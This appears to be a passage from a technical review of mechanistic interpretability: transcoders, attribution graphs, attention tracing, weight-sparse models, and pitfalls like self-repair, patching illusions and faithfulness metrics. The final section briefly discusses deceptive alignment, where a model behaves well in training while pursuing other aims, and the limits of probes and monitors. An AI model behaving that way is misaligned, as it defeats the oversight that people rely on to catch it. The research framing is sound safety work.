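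Texas corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), which no single neuron represents. Removing either neuron 1 or neuron 2 brings the result down to 0, and removing neuron 1 also disables two other features.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that models also have attention superposition, where several heads share one behaviour and each has its own QK circuit. If so, we couldn't assign the behaviour to a single head, even if we knew exactly what the heads do together.

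### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions. It takes an activation vector $x$, computes a long list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function such as the rectifier. Training minimises the error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on active features, so the SAE has to describe each vector with a few features out of a very large number. On the four neurons above, an SAE with six features could learn the six pairs. The learned features can change with the random seed, which Barez and colleagues list among the known problems.

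Like a decoder, an SAE shows what a vector contains, but it isn't restricted to single tokens. (The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces as a refinement of the logit lens, still has that restriction.) Suppose one SAE finds "Dallas" in the stream before an MLP and another finds "Texas" in the MLP's output. We still don't know how the MLP computed "Texas" from "Dallas". *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) explains that an SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If the neurons use a rectifier, a change in "Dallas" passes only through those that are on. The rest of the prompt helps determine which are on, so any influence we measure may hold only for that prompt.

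A transcoder replaces the MLP. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output. In its simplest form it computes

$$a_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b$$

and training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is again an MLP, but a much wider one with few active neurons, and these neurons are the features. Each feature amounts to a rule: when the input matches $e_i$ well enough, add a multiple of $d_i$. An SAE also has vectors that read its input, but they only serve to work out which features are present.

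If feature $s$ writes $d_s$ to the stream and a later feature $t$ reads the stream with $e_t$, then $s$ adds $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$ to the input of $t$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and normalisation is ignored. With an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5, it adds 1.5. The activation changes with the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the transcoder's weights.

### One feature for several layers

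Features for the same concept often recur from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's computation on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a chain of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. Cross-layer transcoders shorten such chains because a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

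With $x^{\ell}$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the true output of the MLP there, the features and the reconstruction are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The training objective adds up the errors of all layers and a penalty for all features:

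$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The function tanh levels off at 1, so each strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, and the total is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active features. The formula includes the length of a feature's output vectors, $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the output vectors.

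Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from October 2024. The largest ones compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the model gave the same top token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, and the original answered them correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors in early layers also change the inputs to later features, so the errors accumulate.

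### Building an attribution graph

Since the substitute model is so often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt they study. They proceed like this:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction.
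3. Fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token, and calculate how strongly each node feeds each later one.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
6. Label the remaining features from examples of text that activate them, and group those with similar roles.

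The third step makes the calculation in the fourth possible. With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is therefore

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all linear routes from one feature to the other, directly through the residual stream or through the OV circuits of heads. The input to a feature is exactly the sum of the edges that lead to it. Suppose that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from "Texas" and 2 from "say a capital". Its activation is 5, and without either contribution it would be 0.

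Removing weak nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so the researchers group features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The task has two subtasks, finding the state and then finding its capital. The model might skip the first if it had memorised a similar sentence.

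In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and "capital" features feed a group that promotes the names of capitals in general ("say a capital"). The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also report a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the model doesn't rely on the "Texas" step alone.

All this describes the substitute model, so they tested it on the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

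In the most direct test of the intermediate step, they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

Changes in the model's answer are better evidence than changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects in the layers before it automatically agree with the graph, while changes in the answer might not. It also matters that they labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects.

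They chose this case because the method worked on it, and they estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other groups can now make such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, presents replications by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

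### Where the graphs fall short

Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so any route traced back to one ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Even a transcoder with no error might compute its output differently from the MLP, because it is trained only to match the MLP's output on the training text. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original model and in its corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Individual links in the graph matched the original model better, with a rank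 correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

Cross-layer features can also hide steps that the model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph is shorter and omits this reinforcement. If the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

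A subtask may have no single feature, just as it may have no single neuron. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Researchers therefore have to use their judgement when they group features in a graph.

By default, the graphs contain only active features, but a model may give an answer because a feature is inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find these features.

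For many prompts, however, the most serious gap is that the graph doesn't explain attention. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show what a head carried but not why it attended to that position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out how the model found that token, which is the main step in an induction head's mechanism.

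### Explaining attention with features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. They start from the attention score $h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k$, where $q$ is the attending position and $k$ the other one. An SAE writes each stream as a sum of features plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives

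$$h_q^\top W_{QK}\, h_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j'\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j' \;+\; \dots$$

with one term for each pair of features, and further terms for the constants and errors. Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, and $a_j'$ and $v_j'$ are those of a feature at the other position. A large positive term means that this pair of features draws the head's attention.

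We also need to know which heads carry the edge between two features. Over several layers, the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. The contribution of head $r$ to an edge is then

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{r}\, v_s\big)\, \alpha^{r}$$

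where $\alpha^{r}$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions. In return, they give up the transcoder's main advantage, because influence through the MLPs is no longer linear.

In the example with Aunt Sally, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from the first name to the title before it. This is the two-step pattern of induction, except that the match depends on the kind of word as well as its identity. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the first group's input at "Sally", the model predicted common aunts' names instead.

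Getting this result required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, partly because later heads start attending to "Sally" when others stop. With the attention of all other heads held fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. Attention superposition could be one reason that a group of heads is still needed.

When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to retrieve "yellow" first and then compare, but found no clear sign of that. Instead, some heads attend from the colour back to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads read changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check whether 18 + 5 is 23. A researcher who decoded the layers to find the intermediate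 answer "yellow" might be looking for a subtask that the model never carries out. Single heads can still matter, since scaling up the output of just one was enough to reverse the answer.

The method explains attention scores, but attention weights also depend on the scores of competing positions. Error terms also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads' attention depends on a "correct answer" feature, but Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model computes it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead splits the space that a head uses for queries and keys into interpretable subspaces, then measures how much of an attention score each subspace explains and how much remains unexplained.

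### Can neurons do the job after all?

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and their errors add to what the researcher fails to understand. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output vector. These coordinates have no special meaning, whereas the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. On verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The attribution method RelP closed the remaining gap to SAE features and needed only about 200 neurons for this task.

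They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model. They used RelP to find 257 neurons, each responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the top five tokens. The researchers selected 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written. The 23 neurons fell into six groups that match those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

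Selecting a tenth of the neurons because their descriptions fit could make almost any circuit look tidy, so the interventions are stronger evidence. For five of the six groups, scaling the neurons up or down changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing only its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

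These results are compatible with superposition, because a task can depend on few neurons even if each of them does other things in other contexts. Some of the neuron descriptions suggest that this happens. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un".

Ameisen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because transcoders clearly outperformed neurons in their tests. But they set all neurons below a certain activation to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that this isn't the same as tracing circuits through neurons. Arora and colleagues, however, compared neurons with SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders. A fair test would compare neurons and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and prompts. Until then, it makes sense to start with neurons because they take less compute, though a circuit of 257 neurons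 is still too large to understand at a glance.

### Training models with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose neurons are less able to share features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept widely.

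They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced the activations of everything else with their averages. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit made the model much worse at the task.

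The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its subtasks can be matched to specific neurons and a specific head. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over forty. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

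Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a post also titled *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they say they mainly hope to build one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. To explain existing models, they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the two at every layer. These results are preliminary, and the sparse model could compute things differently from the ordinary one.

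Small circuits for chosen tasks don't tell us whether the rest of a sparse model is equally clear. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single MLP weights on ordinary text instead. For each weight, they had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as after a verb of speaking. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Suppose that removing it completely raises the model's prediction error by 0.010, and keeping it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.002. The rule then recovers 80% of the effect. They accepted a rule if it recovered at least 75%, if its opposite recovered at most 25%, and if it applied to no more than half of the text. These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed:

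| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models do much better, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects pass. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no short rule that holds up on new text. A rule that holds up describes when a weight matters, and we would still have to find out what the weight contributes to the computation.

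## How can a localisation mislead, and how is an account tested?

Researchers usually localise a behaviour by changing a component and checking the model's answer, but the result can mislead. A component may matter even if the answer stays the same, and it may not carry the information in question even if the answer changes as intended.

### Important components that look dispensable

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a layer's output usually lowers the answer's score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though later components lose that output too, which should make the drop at least as large. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention block and MLP, they measured the direct effect on the top token's score, then replaced that component's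 output with its output on other prompts and measured the total change.

The gap comes from self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one. When the researchers removed the attention block in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention block in layer 20 added much more to the answer's score than before. Some late MLPs normally lower the leading token's score, and they lowered it less once the attention block promoting that token was removed. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a block with a direct effect of 2 would then lower the score by only 0.6.

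Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the first term is the change in the correct token's score after ablation and the second is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it, across several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original effect.

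Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a response by any head or MLP. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation scales up the remaining scores. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it holds the scale fixed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

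Another part comes from erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.3. The head's net contribution was 0.3 from the start, so the model hasn't repaired anything.

Erasure is common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's output points partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs had the same length, the later layer would undo a fifth of the earlier one. The opposition grew when the researchers doubled the earlier layer's output in the next layer's input. When they removed that output, the next layer often wrote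 in the direction of the removed output instead, which would look like self-repair in an ablation experiment. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so what was learned from circuits in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models.

Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit analysis can still work despite self-repair. It only has to establish whether a component matters, and some components matter so much more than others that they stand out even after losing much of their measured effect. Borderline components may still be misclassified, and complete repair would hide a component altogether. To limit the distortion, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or using path patching. If a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, repair may be masking its importance.

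### Pathways that only a patch opens

Patching can also make an irrelevant part of the model look important. If a feature is a direction in activation space, it seems natural to patch only that direction. With a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher replaces an activation $h$ by

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v$$

where $h'$ comes from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the answer as intended even if the model doesn't use $v$ to produce it.

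Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries $x$ to the output.

Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, but it did not change the third value. It used the variation in the first value to make the second nonzero, although the second is zero on every ordinary input.

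Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same problem in GPT-2 Small on the task with John and Mary. The model has to represent which of the two name positions to avoid, and attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. They trained one direction on the neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which hardly contributes to the known circuit, and another on the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the lead of the correct name, where 100% would make the two names equal:

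| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "later components" means the queries of the name mover heads.)

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero is removed. Replacing the entire MLP activation even slightly increases the model's preference for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the patch's success is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned. The residual stream direction passes the same checks.

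Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They point out that a genuine direction can fail the check that removes a direction's ignored part. In the toy network, this check changes the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

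That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires length 1, and at that length the vector gives 5, as does the corresponding vector for the misleading direction. Either way, the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there because rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

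Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. The 46.7% reduction could reflect a very small change in probability, since lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 already counts as about 50%. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, and that three patches of this size would reliably switch the answer.

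Both groups find the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither concludes that this MLP carries it. Patching one direction in that stream switched 74.8% of answers in Makelov and colleagues' experiment and about 70% in Wu and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues could not find the signal in any single head of that layer, and patching the two most important heads together switched less than 20% of answers.

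### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Many researchers check a localisation by editing the model at the suggested place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) calls this a reasonable but incomplete step. A successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, or that the edited component was the only one that would work or the best choice.

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, had suggested that GPT models recall facts in the MLPs of their middle layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should predict which layer is best to edit, but it did not. According to Makelov and colleagues' summary of the finding, an editing method called ROME also works in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

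The form of the edit explains how this is possible. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME changes an MLP's output matrix from $W$ to

$$W' = W + a\,b^\top$$

For neuron activations $x$, the MLP now adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to its usual output. ROME sets $b$ so that this term is large when the subject is the Eiffel Tower, and $a$ so that the term leads the model to output "Rome". The edit can work even if $W$ never contained "Paris", because the new term only has to outweigh the other components' contributions.

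Makelov and colleagues connect this to their misleading directions. They approximated edits in GPT-2 XL by intervening on a single direction of the neuron activations. They scored each approximation by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise, so going from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, every score fell below 0.001. The approximations therefore relied on the same kind of idle pathway as the patch in the toy network.

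This doesn't refute localisation itself, because tracing tests whether the original answer depends on a layer, while editing tests whether a change at that layer can produce a new answer. A successful edit is evidence that changing the layer can control the answer, but showing where a fact is stored requires other evidence. The tracing results may also be partly misleading, because they relied on adding noise, which produced much higher peaks than swapping words did in Zhang and Nanda's comparison.

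### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even without such errors, there may be no single correct account to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions, which map true and false inputs to a true or false output. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

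- Several circuits reproduce the network's behaviour.
- One circuit has several interpretations.
- Several algorithms match the network under interventions.
- One algorithm matches several different subspaces of the network.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a hidden neuron is high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means true for the inputs and the output, the neuron computes AND. If "low" means true instead, it computes OR, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. The network's final output is the same under both interpretations, as long as the neighbouring neurons are reinterpreted to match.

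Méloux and colleagues' results don't show how many rival accounts remain possible for a large language model, where nobody can list them all. The ambiguity is harmless if the rivals agree on everything a researcher wants to predict, as with AND and OR in the example, which are two names for the same computation. It is more serious if two circuits agree only on the tested inputs, because they may disagree on the next one. Méloux and colleagues point to proposals that an explanation should meet several complementary criteria.

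### Faithfulness and the choice of ablation

The simplest measure of a circuit's faithfulness is $m(C)/m(N)$, the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues first subtract a baseline, $m(\emptyset)$, from both the numerator and the denominator, where $m(\emptyset)$ is the value with everything replaced.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that circuit faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation method.

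An invented example shows why. A model has to answer "paris" for France, and we measure the score of "paris" minus that of "tokyo". The full model reaches 4, of which the circuit contributes 3 and the other components 1. We can replace the other components' outputs in three ways:

| Replacement | $m(C)$ | $m(\emptyset)$ | Simple ratio | With baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over many countries | 3 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
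| Values from the same prompt about Japan | 2 | −4 | 50% | 75% |
| Zeros | 1 | 0 | 25% | 25% |

The other components favour neither city when set to their average values, but they favour "tokyo" by 1 when set to their values from the Japan prompt, which lowers the total to 2. The baseline corrects for this, because the Japan prompt as a whole favours "tokyo" by 4.

Replacing activations with zeros also removes a constant signal that the answer should be a capital city. The circuit needs this signal and contributes only 1 without it. Replacing activations with averages preserves the signal, so it tests whether the circuit can pick the right capital, while using zeros also tests whether the circuit can determine that the answer should be a capital. A faithfulness score means little unless the researcher states which ablation they used and what the circuit is supposed to do by itself.

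Averaging over prompts can hide further errors. If the full model has logit differences of 2 and 6 on two prompts and the circuit has 6 and 2, both average 4, so the circuit appears perfectly faithful.

### Completeness, minimality and new inputs

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out the heads responsible for self-repair. Suppose a name mover head gives the correct name a lead of 3, and a normally inactive backup head gives it a lead of 2 when the name mover is missing. A circuit with only the name mover is perfectly faithful. But if we remove the name mover from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit's lead falls to 0, while the model's falls only to 2.

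Wang and colleagues, who traced the circuit for this task, therefore also ask for completeness. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the circuit without $K$ should behave like the full model without $K$:

$$m(C \setminus K) \approx m(N \setminus K)$$

Minimality requires every component in the circuit to make a difference. Removing the backup head alone changes nothing, so researchers who ablated one head at a time would discard it. They therefore test whether removing a component matters once some others have been removed. Without the name mover, removing the backup head lowers the lead from 2 to 0, so the backup head belongs in the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so researchers have to sample them.

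An account should also predict the model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to build the account. Errors are especially informative, because assuming that the model does the task correctly is enough to predict its correct answers. The account of GPT-2's name circuit correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause mistakes, and the account of bracket counting in a sparse model correctly predicted failures on long nested lists.

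### Testing an algorithm

A circuit can pass all these tests while the researcher misunderstands what its components compute. Two further methods test a stated algorithm.

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing an activation with one from an input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. Suppose we think an MLP's output depends only on the sum of two numbers. If we run the model on 25 + 7 but insert the MLP's output from 14 + 18, the model should still answer 32. If it often fails on such pairs, the MLP's output probably contains something else the model needs, such as one of the original numbers.

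An interchange intervention uses an input that should make a difference, and the hypothesis has to predict the new answer. Take the sum 1 + 2 + 3 and replace an activation with the one from 10 + 20 + 40:

| What the activation represents | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The first number | 15 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 33 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 61 |
| The final sum | 70 |

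Ordinary patching would show only that the original answer, 6, became less likely. Here, an answer of 33 supports an algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third, and 61 supports one that starts with the last two. Wu and colleagues measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions in which the model gives the predicted answer. A score of 100% means that the algorithm describes the model faithfully for the interventions tested. Such scores are rare, but Wu and colleagues report about 85% for an account of how the model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task.

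The prediction used to test an account has to be demanding. Wu and colleagues criticise Makelov and colleagues' experiment on facts because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. This tests only the algorithm "return the other prompt's answer", which almost any model would satisfy somewhere. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. Méloux and colleagues' results show that several algorithms can pass, so a researcher should also test the plausible rivals, preferably on inputs where they predict different answers.

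### A framework with five dimensions

Barez and colleagues combine many of these tests in a proposed standard for the field. They complain that researchers use incompatible measures, often choose favourable examples and leave out simple baselines. Their framework has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
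| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the account cover? | Share of inputs on which the components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost without them, and kept with only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

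"Completeness" is broader here than in Wang and colleagues' test, which removes the same components from a circuit and the full model, then compares the two. For causal validity, Barez and colleagues define a component set's specificity as its effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on control behaviours, using absolute values throughout.

In Fartale and colleagues' experiment, disabling the recall components lowered accuracy by 15% on recall and 2% on reasoning, so specificity is 15/(15 + 2) = 0.88. Disabling random components lowered both by 2%, which gives 0.5. The score also depends on the number of control tasks. With ten that each lost 2%, the same recall components would score 15/(15 + 20) = 0.43, so scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same controls.

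Barez and colleagues ask researchers to settle on the model and behaviour first, then choose baselines, vary seeds and settings, measure all five dimensions, and report failures along with successes. They acknowledge that their formulas aren't the only reasonable ones, that cut-offs may be arbitrary, and that the full programme could require too many resources for large studies. They describe it as a starting point for standardisation.

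### Does safety work need the full mechanism?

These standards are demanding, and researchers disagree about whether practical work must meet them. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach, which develops safety interventions and judges them on proxy tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. Gao and colleagues take the ambitious approach, hoping to build one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3.

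The pragmatic case is that a tool can work without a correct account of the mechanism. A probe that flags dangerous requests must be accurate on the requests it receives, but the model need not use the information the probe reads. ROME changes facts by editing layers that may not store them. A full account of the mechanism is also far off. Even in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, most weights lack a reliable short rule, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no unique mechanism.

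The ambitious case depends on situations nobody has tested. Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures may fail against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. A probe trained on observed behaviour has a similar weakness, because the correlation it relies on may break when the model's situation changes. An account of the mechanism could predict when the correlation will break.

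A readout from one layer may also pick up content that the model is about to discard. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce several candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. For "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They haven't tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a monitor could flag a candidate feature that never affects the answer.

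Barez and colleagues list false confidence from incomplete or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. They also note that components outside a circuit may handle unusual cases.

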